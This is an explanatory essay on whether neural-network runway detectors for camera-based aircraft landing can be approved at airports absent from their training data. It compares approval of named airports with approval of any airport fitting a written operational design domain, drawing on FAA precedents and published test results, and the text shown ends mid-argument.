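# Runway recognition at unfamiliar airports: how airports differ and whether learned landing systems can be approved beyond their training data

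## How a camera-based landing system finds a runway, and why the airport matters

A camera-based landing system uses images from an onboard camera to work out where the aircraft is relative to a runway. Pilots have always done this by eye. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from the Airbus research subsidiary Acubed, describes how student pilots learn the "sight picture". After many landings, they can judge from the runway's apparent size and shape how far out they are and whether they are on the approach path.

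Some airliners can already land themselves, but they depend on equipment at the airport, chiefly the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio transmitters beside the runway mark out the approach path. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, note that existing automatic landing is costly to install and maintain and reduces the number of aircraft an airport can receive per hour. A camera needs no transmitters on the ground and, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes, does not rely directly on satellite navigation. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, therefore treat camera-based landing as a backup for when satellite signals or the ILS fail or are jammed.

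Most current designs find the runway with neural networks trained on pictures of runways at particular airports. Airports differ in their painted markings, lights and surrounding landscape. A regulator therefore has to decide whether it can approve such a system for an airport that was not in the training pictures, and on what evidence.

### The parts of a runway

The threshold is where the part of a runway available for landing begins. On most large runways, it is marked by a painted line, followed by a row of long parallel threshold stripes that engineers often call the "piano". Beyond them is the runway's number, which gives its compass direction in tens of degrees, with a letter (L, C or R) where parallel runways share a direction. The centreline runs down the middle. The aiming point, towards which a pilot steers the descent, lies about 300 metres beyond the threshold, between two broad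 painted rectangles. Approach lights are placed before the threshold, in line with the runway, and help pilots find the runway in darkness or poor visibility.

### One approach in three stages

On 31 March 2021 the Swiss company Daedalean flew a prototype in Florida with observers from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the flights. A small Cessna carried one camera under its right wing. Its first approach was a four-degree descent to Sebastian Municipal Airport's runway 10, which is 975 metres long and 23 metres wide.

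The camera took 12-megapixel pictures, in which the runway at first filled only a small patch. A runway detector, a neural network that locates runways in images, drew a rectangular box around that patch. Ordinary software then followed the box from picture to picture. This tracking mattered more than planned because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. During deliberately sharp turns on later approaches, the system lost the runway for a few seconds.

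Next, the software enlarged the box to three times its size, cut out that part of the picture and scaled it to 128 by 128 pixels. A separate network, the runway extractor, reduced the cutout to six numbers: the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet in the picture if extended; three angles describing the tilt of the scene and the spread of the edges; and the distance in pixels to the threshold. The system needs six numbers because the aircraft's pose, its position and orientation relative to the runway, consists of three coordinates and three angles.

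The remaining steps used geometry and involved no learning. A formula calculated a pose from the six numbers and a stored runway width. It needed the width because a narrow runway nearby looks the same in a single picture as a wide one far away. A filter then smoothed the successive poses. Guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles (3.5 kilometres) out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the approach.

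*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from Airbus, Thales and several French research bodies, still uses the same three stages and credits them to Daedalean. Designs differ mainly in what the middle stage should detect. Many systems find the runway's four corners in the image, then use the corners' known positions on the ground to calculate where the camera must be. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided relying on corners alone, because trees can hide them and the near ones drop out of view once the aircraft crosses the threshold. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) proposes detecting the runway's lines for much the same reason.

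The network has to locate runway features very precisely. A runway of width *W* at distance *d* appears roughly *w* = *fW*/*d* pixels wide, where *f* is a constant of the camera, so *d* = *fW*/*w*. If the runway is ten pixels wide at four kilometres, an error of one pixel in its width shifts the estimated distance by about 400 metres. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that a runway several kilometres away may be under ten pixels wide, and that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated pose by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach. In Theau and Ducoffe's test on 1,000 simulated images, the median position error was about 70 metres when position was calculated from the true corners and about 201 metres when it was calculated from corners found by a trained network.

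### Learning runways, or learning airports

Nobody writes rules that tell the detector or the extractor what a runway looks like. People, or software that knows the runway's coordinates, first label a large set of pictures with the right answers. The network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers step by step to reduce the average error on the labelled pictures:

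$$E_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(\hat f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a picture, *y*ᵢ its label, *f̂*(*x*ᵢ) the network's output and *m* a measure of how far the output lies from the label. A passenger cares instead about *E*out, the expected error over all the pictures the system will process in service. A network that had memorised its training pictures could have a very small *E*in and a very large *E*out. Balduzzi and colleagues set out a guarantee from learning theory that, with high probability, *E*out exceeds *E*in by no more than a margin that shrinks as the number of training pictures grows. The guarantee holds only if the training pictures are a fair sample of those processed in service. Under distribution shift, this condition fails because the pictures a model was trained on differ from those it processes in use.

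Adding pictures does not help much if they all come from the same places. The training set of the original LARD dataset holds 14,433 synthetic pictures of 32 runways at 16 airports, or about 451 per runway. Ducoffe and colleagues deliberately kept the number per runway in the hundreds, because thousands of near-identical views of one runway could lead a model to memorise it. For predicting performance at a new airport, the effective sample size is arguably closer to the 16 airports than to the 14,433 pictures.

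Training can also teach a network to use the wrong clues. If a river always bends just to the left of one training runway's threshold, the bend helps to locate the threshold as reliably as the paint does, and a network that uses it will score well until it is tested on a runway without a river. Valentin and colleagues point out that test results alone cannot easily distinguish a network that has learned a mechanism from one that relies on coincidences. They therefore split a network's internal signals into 512 components and classed each as "content" if it behaved alike across four sources of imagery and as "style" if it did not. The network's answers depended almost entirely on content, which is good evidence that it was not relying on haze or colour tint. It is weaker evidence that the network was not relying on landmarks at particular airports, since the river would bend the same way in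 all four sources and could well be classed as content.

Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on new X-Plane pictures but, because of distribution shift, poorly on those from every other source. A detector can also learn too broad a pattern. While cruising between airports, the Florida prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which must have looked like a long strip with a threshold at each end.

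Engineers usually test a model on held-out airports, which they keep out of its training data. Splitting the pictures at random would put neighbouring frames from the same approach in both the training and test sets, so the model could score well from memory. Bougacha and colleagues split LARD 2.0 by airport, using about half of its 260 airports for training and half for testing. Daedalean ran a small version of the same test at Vero Beach, an airport absent from its training data. On one runway, the prototype gave good guidance in two of four approaches, but in the other two it picked up a parallel runway first and withheld guidance. All three approaches to the airport's longer runway went well. There were too few flights to tell how much of the trouble came from the unfamiliar airport and how much from the parallel runway.

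### How engineers score a detector

Most published tests score the box rather than the pose. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The same error in pixels lowers IoU more when the runway appears small in the image. A two-pixel sideways shift gives an IoU of 0.96 for a box 100 pixels square, but 0.67 for a box 10 pixels square.

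Mean average precision (mAP) combines results from many pictures into one score from 0 to 1. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and an engineer who accepts boxes of lower confidence will find more runways but also get more false boxes. Average precision summarizes this trade-off across all confidence cutoffs. A score of 1 means the detector found every runway and ranked no false box above a true one. The version called mAP50 counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5, while plain mAP usually averages over stricter requirements as well. One detector that Bougacha and colleagues tested on their held-out airports scored 0.97 on mAP50 and 0.70 on mAP, because it found nearly all the runways but placed many of the boxes loosely. Even a high mAP doesn't show how exact the pose will be, which depends on the extractor and the geometry.

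### Conditions on paper and pictures in flight

An operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, includes it among the new concepts needed for machine learning. The paper gives applicants early objectives, not settled rules. In LARD 2.0, the ODD runs from six kilometres to 280 metres before the threshold, allows the aircraft to stray up to three degrees to either side, and requires threshold stripes and good weather. Daedalean's limits required daylight, visibility of at least four kilometres, a hard surface in fair repair, and a clearly visible centreline and runway number. Both documents specify the aircraft's position in degrees and metres, but they describe the airport in a few words and don't restrict the surrounding landscape.

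An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the training data, can therefore still fall inside the ODD. Daedalean trained its model on runways in Europe and Florida, so a well-painted runway on a salt flat in perfect weather could meet every written limit and still resemble nothing in the training set. Balduzzi and colleagues designed a check to catch such inputs, partly by running four copies of the extractor and measuring how much their outputs differ, but the check was unfinished and switched off during the Florida flights.

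### Why unfamiliar airports matter in practice

Airports without an ILS have the most to gain from camera-based landing. Airbus wants its Vision Landing Application, which it announced for the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, to eventually bring automatic landing to airports that lack advanced ground equipment. The system analyses runway features from onboard cameras in real time, and Airbus also wants it to supply an additional, independent source of position. The company describes the technology as research that is "far from commercial certification". Wormald interviewed Matthieu Gallas, who leads autonomy work at Airbus, for *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*. Gallas spoke of remote airstrips as a destination and counted unequipped airfields among the real-world complexities the system must handle.

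Collecting pictures at every such place would be slow. Airbus's earlier ATTOL project, which achieved automatic landings by image recognition in 2020, used about 450 of its more than 500 test flights to gather video, according to ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020). Synthetic pictures are cheaper, but the public supply favors busy airports, which generally have an ILS already. Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite imagery. A remote strip is likely to be both absent from that list and badly photographed.

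In *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, Comoglio (2026) reported in October that Airbus had concluded Optimate, a three-year project on automated gate-to-gate operations, after 500 hours of tests on the tarmac. These ground tests provide no evidence about recognising a runway from the air.

### Three views on approval

The most cautious view is that a regulator should approve a learned landing system only at named airports where the applicant has tested it. A more permissive view is that the regulator should approve it at any airport that fits a written description, whether or not that airport was in the network's training data. Others would allow it wherever an onboard airport database can confirm that the runway in the camera image is the intended one.

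The disagreement is largely about facts. How much accuracy does a detector lose at an airport that was not in its training data, and which differences between airports cause the loss? Can a written description capture those differences, or will any list omit some of them? Can an aircraft detect during the approach that an airport is unfamiliar, early enough for the crew to do something else? When an operator wants to add an airport, or a familiar airport moves its runway threshold, how much of the original evidence does the applicant have to produce again?

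## The case for approving named airports only

The simplest way to decide where a learned landing system may operate is to keep a list of approved runways. An applicant flies the system at an airport, compares its guidance with an independent record of the aircraft's position, and looks for the cause of anything that went wrong. If the results are good enough, the regulator adds the runway to the list. The system gives no guidance anywhere else. No regulator or manufacturer seems to have argued in these terms for listing runways for learned perception, so the case here is a reconstruction based on early test results and the rules for other kinds of landing.

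### Why test every airport

If approval covers only named airports, the applicant tests the system at every airport where it will operate. To approve a network for untested airports, the regulator has to believe that good results at some airports will carry over to others. Many likely failures are also caused by features of a particular airport. If a network confuses a nearby road with the runway, the road will be there on every approach, so a few test flights will probably expose the problem before any passengers are aboard.

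The Florida prototype's development data give this argument some support. Balduzzi and colleagues held out some approaches to runways that the network had seen in training, and held out other runways entirely. For runways in the training data, the median error in locating the threshold was 1.1 pixels at Buochs in Switzerland, 1.8 at Valkaria in Florida and 5.8 at Brno in the Czech Republic. For the excluded runways, it was 17.3 pixels. They concluded that the model had "memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set".

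The result at Brno is another reason to approve only named airports. The network had trained on that runway, yet its median threshold error there was five times the error at Buochs. It also underestimated its uncertainty. If its estimates were right, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but at Brno only 28% of threshold errors did, almost the same as the 27% on runways it had never seen. Training at an airport is therefore no substitute for testing there, and an average over all the airports used in training would have hidden the problem.

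### Low-visibility landings

Regulators already approve the most demanding landings runway by runway. Landing categories depend on the decision height, which is how low the aircraft may descend before the crew must see the runway, and on the runway visual range, which is how far a pilot can see along it. The FAA's 2018 circular on all-weather operations gives the usual limits for Category I as a decision height of 200 feet above the runway and a visual range of 1,800 feet. For Category II, the limits are 100 feet and 1,000 feet. Category III limits are lower still, and sometimes there is no decision height.

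The FAA approves the ground equipment, the aircraft and the airline separately. The FAA's *Procedures for the Evaluation and Approval of Facilities* (2022) covers the ground equipment. A facility built for Category III typically has monitors that detect a degraded radio signal, backup transmitters, backup power, and lights set into the runway. Staff responsible for technical operations, air traffic, airports, aeronautical information and flight standards each complete checklists for the runway, and the Flight Standards Service authorizes the operation based on those checklists. The FAA gives an airline permission for Category III in paragraph C060 of the airline's operations specifications, the document that sets out what the airline may do.

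The practice is decades old. An earlier FAA circular refers readers to a 1980 order on approving facilities for Category III. The practice also exists outside the United States. Uganda CAA's *All Weather (CAT II, CAT III and Low Visibility) Operations* (2023) has an appendix on assessing a runway and its surroundings.

Uneven ground before the threshold shows how such an assessment works. Category II crews normally judge their decision height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below. The American equipment rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require it to show the height of the main wheels above the terrain. If the approach crosses a valley 30 feet below the runway, the altimeter will read 100 feet when the wheels are only 70 feet above runway level. On a three-degree descent, a crew that waited for that reading would decide about 570 feet farther along the approach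 than intended.

If the ground under the approach has a dip of known depth, a procedure designer can allow for it by publishing a different radio altimeter reading for the decision height. Ground that rises and falls abruptly is harder to allow for, so the FAA marks some procedures "RA NA", meaning that crews may not use the radio altimeter to set the decision height. They usually decide whether to land when they reach the inner marker, a radio beacon at a fixed point on the approach. For these procedures, someone has surveyed the ground, found that the radio altimeter would be unreliable there and provided a replacement.

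The FAA evaluates runways for automatic landing only where they have Category II or III procedures, according to Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*. Elsewhere, pilots have to judge for themselves whether the runway's slope, the ground before it and the quality of the ILS permit a safe automatic landing. A pilot who knows how an ILS works can make that judgement, but it is much harder to see how a pilot could judge whether a neural network will work on an unfamiliar runway.

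### Difficult approaches and difficult airports

Some satellite-guided approaches, called RNP AR ("required navigation performance, authorization required"), follow curved paths between mountains. To fly them, an airline needs specific authorization covering its aircraft, navigation data and crew training. The aircraft must stay within a stated distance of the path, sometimes as little as a tenth of a nautical mile, and must alert the crew if it can't ensure this. A designer draws each path for a particular runway, routing it around surveyed obstacles.

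Under the FAA's 2018 circular, the agency's Flight Technologies and Procedures Division approves special procedures, which the FAA does not publish for general use. The inspector assigned to the airline issues the procedure, but must first consult the Flight Standards office responsible for the airport.

Federal rules also single out airports that are hard for pilots. *Pilot in command airport qualification* (eCFR, section 121.445) says the FAA may designate an airport as special because of its terrain, obstructions or complex procedures. With some exceptions, an airline may not send a captain there unless the captain or the second in command has flown into the airport within the past 12 months. A captain can also qualify by studying approved pictures of the airport, which is about the closest equivalent in the pilot rules to adding images of an airport to a learned system's training data.

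Updating this list takes little paperwork. In a notice, the FAA (2015) told inspectors to inform their airlines that Kathmandu's airport (VNKT) was now on it. In a later notice, the FAA (2023) told inspectors where to find the list and its revision history.

Unlike a list of approved airports, however, the special-airport list names only the exceptions, and captains need no special qualification for the rest. The FAA can do this because its staff can recognize a difficult airport from its terrain and procedures. Nobody can yet predict from a chart where a runway detector will fail, so a cautious regulator might forbid its use at any airport where it hasn't been tested.

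Emergency autoland in light aircraft is a weaker precedent for a list of approved airports. Garmin's Autoland system takes over if the pilot is incapacitated, chooses an airport and lands there. AVweb's *Garmin Announces Emergency Autoland* reports that the runway needs a hard surface and a GPS approach with vertical guidance. Garmin says the system also weighs weather, fuel, runway length, terrain and obstacles. For the Piper M600, Twin & Turbine gives a preferred runway length of 5,000 feet and a minimum of 4,500 feet. ASDNews' *Garmin Autoland and Autothrottle Now Certified for Retrofit* (2025) reports that by August 2025 owners of some King Air 350 aircraft could have the system added.

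Any airport may meet these conditions, so this precedent favours approval by written description. Such approval works here because GPS guidance does not depend on what the runway looks like and engineers know where GPS is weak. Garmin's Phil Straub told Avionics News (2021) that GPS altitude is not accurate enough for automatic landing and that "not all runways are flat", so the aircraft also needs a radar altimeter to measure its height above the runway.

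### Where the comparison fails

In all these precedents, someone tests a known mechanism against surveyed ground. An engineer with a profile of the valley before a runway threshold can calculate what the radio altimeter will read there, and a test flight then checks the calculation. No comparable formula predicts a neural network's errors from a description of an airport, so nearly all the evidence has to come from test flights.

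They cannot carry much when the failures are rare. Suppose that the system fails on each approach with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* approaches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that *n* clean approaches leave plausible at the usual level of confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 25 approaches without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%. To show a rate below one in a million this way, the applicant would need about three million approaches to the same runway without a failure. Balduzzi and colleagues classed undetected wrong guidance on a fully autonomous aircraft as catastrophic, so a limit of 11% is far too high. Testing can therefore be relied on to find a failure before passengers are aboard only if that failure recurs on most approaches.

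The real approaches were not independent either. Daedalean collected its 25 training approaches to Sebastian's runway 10 on only three flights, which can have covered very little of the year's weather and light.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, give an extreme example. They examined small networks that learned to follow the centreline after touchdown from simulated pictures of one runway at Grant County International Airport. A network trained only on afternoon pictures had a mean squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon pictures and 68.9 at night. A network trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night pictures did better at night, but its error was still 15.7, compared with 3.7 in the afternoon.

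These networks worked on pictures shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, so the figures don't indicate how well a modern landing system would perform. They do show that naming the runway isn't enough to establish how a system will perform there. With a list of approved airports, the regulator doesn't have to generalize from one airport to another, but still has to generalize from the test days to all other days. Each airport on the list would need its own limits on light, weather and perhaps season, and the applicant would have to test the system across the conditions those limits allow.

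### What the data would cost

Balduzzi and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the labelling work for one runway. An approach lasts about 90 seconds and the camera records six frames a second, which makes 540 frames. A trained person needs about 20 seconds to label each frame, or three hours for the approach. At that rate, labelling 25 approaches to one runway takes 75 hours.

Bougacha and colleagues list close to 980 runways at their 260 airports. They appear to count each direction of a strip as a separate runway, which suits an estimate of labelling time because each direction needs its own approaches. Labelling 25 approaches to each runway would take about 73,500 hours, or 41 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

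Most of that labour is avoidable. At 80 knots, an aircraft moves about seven metres between frames, so consecutive pictures are nearly identical. The Airbus training set in *Keyline Detection with YOLO* contains 6,730 real pictures from 230 approaches at 95 airports, or about 29 pictures per approach. Labelling that many would cut the time for one approach from three hours to about ten minutes. The saving might be smaller, since the Airbus labels cover four corners and five lines for every runway in view and may take longer than 20 seconds per picture.

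Automatic labelling saves more work. For *BARS* (2022), a dataset of runway images, annotators grouped pictures of the same runway and worked out the proportions between the runway and its markings. They then outlined only the runway in the remaining pictures, and software placed the markings. This method works well for a list of named airports, because the applicant will have many pictures of each runway.

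Software can do almost all of the labelling of synthetic pictures because the positions of the camera and the runway are already known. Bougacha and colleagues marked the threshold stripes on 500 pictures by hand for a calibration step, and could then label every picture from one source in a few minutes. Ducoffe and colleagues present the ease of adding new runways as a major benefit of their generator.

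Real pictures are harder to label automatically because the software needs the aircraft's exact position. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres in their GPS record. A sideways error of that size would shift the projected outline by nearly half the width of Sebastian's 23-metre runway. With a more precise receiver and a good record of the aircraft's attitude, people might need to check only a sample. The last row of the table is based on checking one frame in a hundred, at 20 seconds each.

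| Labelling method, for 25 approaches per runway | Frames handled by a person, per runway | Hours per runway | Hours for 980 runways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame by hand | 13,500 | 75 | 73,500 |
| About 29 frames per approach by hand | about 730 | 4.1 | about 4,000 |
| Automatic labels, 1% checked by hand | 135 | 0.75 | 735 |

None of these savings reduces the flying required. Daedalean needed three two-hour flights for just over 40 approaches in Florida, or about nine minutes per approach. At that rate, 25 approaches to each of 980 runways would take about 3,700 flight hours, not counting travel between airports. With selective labelling, flying becomes about as large a task as labelling, and a flight hour costs far more than an hour of labelling.

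The labelling figures also apply more to training than to approval. An applicant can test the finished system by comparing its guidance with a precise record of the aircraft's position, without labelling any pictures.

### Objections to a list

Cost alone does not rule out a list of a few hundred large airports. A manufacturer that sells to airlines could probably afford several thousand hours of flying, spread over several years, but the cost is a serious obstacle for a small company. Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect a separate test set, partly because their system was still in its design phase and partly because of the time and money involved.

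The cost of test flights would also determine which airports got onto the list. A strip with two flights a week would need roughly as many test approaches as a runway with two hundred a day, so an applicant has good reason to start with busy airports, which need the system least. Acubed described its aim as aircraft that can "land autonomously almost anywhere", but a list would require test flights instead of equipment at every airport. That may well be cheaper, though approval for remote strips would come later.

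A strict list could do harm in an emergency. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses and there isn't enough fuel to reach a listed runway, an untested runway is better than none. A regulator could write an exception for emergencies, as long as the system still worked at unlisted airports and somebody had estimated how well.

A list of approved airports also becomes outdated as airports repaint runways and move thresholds, because each change weakens the evidence from earlier flights. Software changes may be a bigger problem. If an applicant retrains the network to fix a fault at one airport, this alters the same parameters that gave good results at all the others. Every airport on the list then needs to be tested again, unless the applicant can show that the change was harmless elsewhere.

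Approvals of older equipment can also become outdated. When 5G mobile transmitters in the United States raised doubts about radio altimeters, the FAA had to determine which ones were still reliable. AirlineRatings' *FAA clears almost 80 per cent of US airline fleet* reports that the agency planned to bar aircraft with susceptible altimeters from low-visibility landings where 5G was in use. Because the fault was in a known device, the FAA could clear most of the airline fleet by clearing 13 altimeters. A fault in a neural network's perception might have to be traced airport by airport.

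Airlines could keep some entries up to date at little extra cost. An airliner landing by ILS could run the camera system in the background and record where the two disagreed. A busy runway would supply thousands of approaches a year in all seasons, far more than any test campaign, and a sudden rise in disagreements would indicate that something had changed. The method would require an ILS or another precise source of position.

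## The case for approving any airport that fits a written description

Regulators rarely approve an aircraft airport by airport. An airliner's flight manual gives limits such as the highest airport elevation, the strongest tailwind and the steepest runway slope, and the crew may use any suitable runway within them. A learned landing system could have similar limits. The applicant would describe the runways, light and weather the system can handle, then test it at a sample of airports that fit the description. The regulator would then approve it for the rest of those airports. EASA notes that aviation engineers already record the conditions for which they design a product, though less formally than machine learning needs.

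Runways suit this approach because their builders follow published standards. The FAA's marking standard, for example, divides paved runways into visual, non-precision and precision types, so precision runways across the United States have much the same markings. A written description would also cover airports that open after the system is approved.

Approving a written description can also make better use of test evidence. If an applicant flies 3,000 test approaches at 130 airports, approving the airports by name leaves about 23 approaches to support each one, while all 3,000 support a claim about any airport that fits the description. This advantage holds only if the airports are alike in the ways that affect the network's performance.

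### Two published descriptions

EASA describes these limits in an operational domain for the whole system and, in finer detail, in an ODD for the part that contains the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, quote the agency's definition of an ODD as operating conditions "including but not limited to environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". Because the restrictions can be geographical, an applicant could limit an ODD to Florida, or even to a single airport. A list of named airports is therefore a very narrow ODD, and the dispute is about how far beyond the tested airports an approval may reach.

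Balduzzi and colleagues wrote their operating limits for a light aircraft landing by day, while Bougacha and colleagues wrote theirs for a dataset of major commercial airports.

| Condition | Balduzzi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (about 560 m to 3.7 km) | 280 m to 6 km |
| Sideways angle | Under 5°, measured from a point 2 km beyond the threshold | Up to 3°, measured from the threshold |
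| Vertical angle | 2.5° to 8°, measured from a point 46 m beyond the threshold | 1.8° to 5.2°, measured from a point 305 m beyond the threshold |
| Heading relative to the runway | Within 30° | Within 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Roll | Under 30° | Up to 30° at first, then 15°, then 10° |
| Markings | Centreline and runway number clearly visible, in any colour that contrasts with the surface | Threshold stripes |
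| Surface | Hard and fairly maintained | No separate limit; major commercial airports only |
| Light and weather | Daylight, sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility of at least 4 km, all seasons | Optimal weather |
| Parallel runways | Allowed if the pilot or another system picks one | Allowed |

The two limits on sideways angle allow very different distances from the centreline, although they look similar. At 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, Daedalean's limit allows the aircraft to be up to about 224 metres to the side. The limit in LARD 2.0 allows about 29 metres there, because its angle starts at the threshold, while Daedalean's starts two kilometres beyond it.

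Ranges set separately for each parameter can also be inconsistent with each other. Daedalean's limits allow heights of up to 2,300 feet above the ground, but an aircraft two nautical miles out at the steepest permitted angle is only about 1,730 feet above the runway, so the upper part of the height range applies only where the ground under the approach lies well below the runway. EASA wants applicants to record dependencies between parameters where appropriate, and Bougacha and colleagues do so for roll and heading by tightening the limits as the aircraft gets closer.

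The descriptions are much less exact about the runway itself. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the system to work on precision and non-precision runways and don't mention visual ones, but one of their test runways, 12L at Vero Beach, is visual. It probably falls within the limits because it meets their stated conditions of being active, marked and hard-surfaced, but a pilot reading the document could reasonably conclude that it doesn't.

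They also state that the system must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway. This is a performance requirement, whereas the table lists conditions of use. The difference matters because an applicant can write a limit that excludes snow or darkness, but can hardly exclude taxiways, which most airports have.

### Turning conditions into requirements on pictures

A network receives pixels rather than terms like "six kilometres" or "fairly maintained", so engineers have to translate each condition into something they can measure in a picture.

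Geometry predicts how wide a runway will appear from a given distance. A typical LARD 2.0 picture is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, which gives a camera constant *f* of about 887 pixels. A runway *W* metres wide at a distance of *d* metres then appears *w* = *fW*/*d* pixels wide. A 45-metre runway takes up about 7 pixels at six kilometres and 143 pixels at 280 metres, so the detector has to handle all the widths in that range. A 23-metre runway at six kilometres would take up 3.4 pixels. The ODD sets no minimum width, although its requirement for threshold stripes excludes many smaller runways.

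The same geometry helps explain the heading limit. If the aircraft is three degrees to the side and its nose points 24 degrees off the runway's direction, the threshold appears at most 27 degrees from the centre of the picture. The picture's edge is at 30 degrees, so the threshold stays in view, at least while the wings are level.

Light and weather are harder to express as measurable limits. Balduzzi and colleagues required their extractor to work on pictures with a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5. Ordinary software can calculate these numbers for every frame, but they are only stand-ins for the original condition that a person should be able to tell the runway from its background. For example, a dark hangar beside a pale runway raises the contrast of the whole picture without making the runway's edges any clearer.

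Dario and colleagues describe two attempts to make the translation systematic. Cappi and colleagues (2024) derived two kinds of requirement from a landing system's ODD: geometric values, calculated by projecting the aircraft's position into the image, and visual features that people normally use to find a runway. They then checked whether the original LARD dataset represented that ODD. Kaakai and colleagues (2023) instead described the ODD in terms of the data and expressed the system's safety concerns in the same terms.

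Data also reflect how often each condition occurs, which a range does not specify. Bougacha and colleagues drew positions evenly from the whole permitted cone, ten per runway for each of three distance segments. Airliners mostly fly close to the centreline, so the average score over these pictures would differ from the average score in service, even at the same airports. The learning-theory guarantee that links training error to error in service requires training data with the right frequencies as well as the right ranges.

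### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD early in a project. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue that this works when people understand the environment well, but that in complex settings the description is often incomplete. They say the links between parameters are especially hard to specify in advance, and they propose collecting data first and calculating the ODD from it.

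Each recorded situation becomes a point *x*ᵢ, a list of numbers such as distance, height and sun angle. A new situation *x* receives a score from every recorded point, and the method combines these scores:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\Big), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

The score *α*ᵢ is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ, which the method sets from the spacing of neighbouring points, controls how quickly the score falls. A situation belongs to the ODD if its combined score *α* reaches a threshold, which engineers calibrate on held-out records. If they also have examples known to be outside the ODD, the method makes the scores of nearby points fall faster until those examples score low enough.

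For example, Daedalean's Florida training runways were 19, 23 and 46 metres wide. An expert might summarize them as "19 to 46 metres", which would include the 32-metre runway 12R at Vero Beach. If each recorded width has a reach of 5 metres, the combined score at 32 metres is about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would exclude 12R because no recorded width is close to 32 metres.

Yet the prototype gave good guidance on all three of its approaches to 12R. Perhaps the gap in widths didn't matter, or perhaps training runways in Europe had filled it. Either way, the method measures how close a new case is to the recorded ones using only the parameters that engineers chose to record. It can find gaps and dependencies among those parameters, but it can't identify any that the engineers left out.

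### Airports that match on paper

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a location by the surrounding terrain, the runway's width, length and type, and whether parallel runways are in view. The table below applies a similar description to two of their Florida runways and to an invented strip in a desert.

| Parameter | Sebastian, runway 10 | Vero Beach, runway 12L | Invented desert strip |
|---|---|---|---|
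| Width | 23 m | 23 m | 23 m |
| Surface | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Marking type | Non-precision | Visual | Non-precision |
| Terrain class | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Other parallel runways | None | One | None |

If the description stopped after width and surface, the Florida runways would have identical descriptions. The last row distinguishes them by listing the parallel runway that the prototype twice detected first at 12L. This is a reason to include more parameters in the description.

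The desert strip matches Sebastian in every row. But its pale concrete on pale sand looks very different to a camera from a runway surrounded by Florida's vegetation, and the edges that the extractor needs may be faint. An engineer could repair the description by splitting "hard" into asphalt and concrete, and "flat" into desert and grassland. That would distinguish these two airports, but another pair with matching descriptions might still look different because one has a canal beside the runway or shadows from nearby trees.

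Each repair also multiplies the combinations to be tested. Three width bands, two kinds of pavement, three marking types, six terrain classes and three possible numbers of parallel runways make 324 combinations, even without season or light. LARD 2.0 has 260 airports, and Daedalean's data came from 14. An applicant would have to assume that most parameters act independently, so that good results on concrete and good results in deserts imply good results on concrete in deserts. That assumption could easily fail for the invented strip.

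Something similar seems to have happened with real runways. A regulator reading Daedalean's written limits would have had no reason to expect such different errors at Buochs and Brno.

### Whether held-out airports can reveal a missing parameter

The main objection to approval by description is that nobody knows which properties of an airport affect a network's performance. The parameters people would naturally choose, such as marking type, may not be the ones that affect its errors. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions of the task. Requiring a complete ODD from those engineers means requiring a specification they were unable to write.

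Supporters can reply that an applicant doesn't need to know the parameters in advance, because tests at held-out airports will reveal the important ones. The applicant would group held-out airports that share a description and compare the system's errors within each group. If errors differ much more between matching airports than between days at one airport, the description is probably missing a parameter. Engineers can then look for a shared feature in pictures from the airports with the largest errors, and either add it as a parameter or exclude airports that have it.

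I find this reply persuasive for common features and much less so for rare ones.

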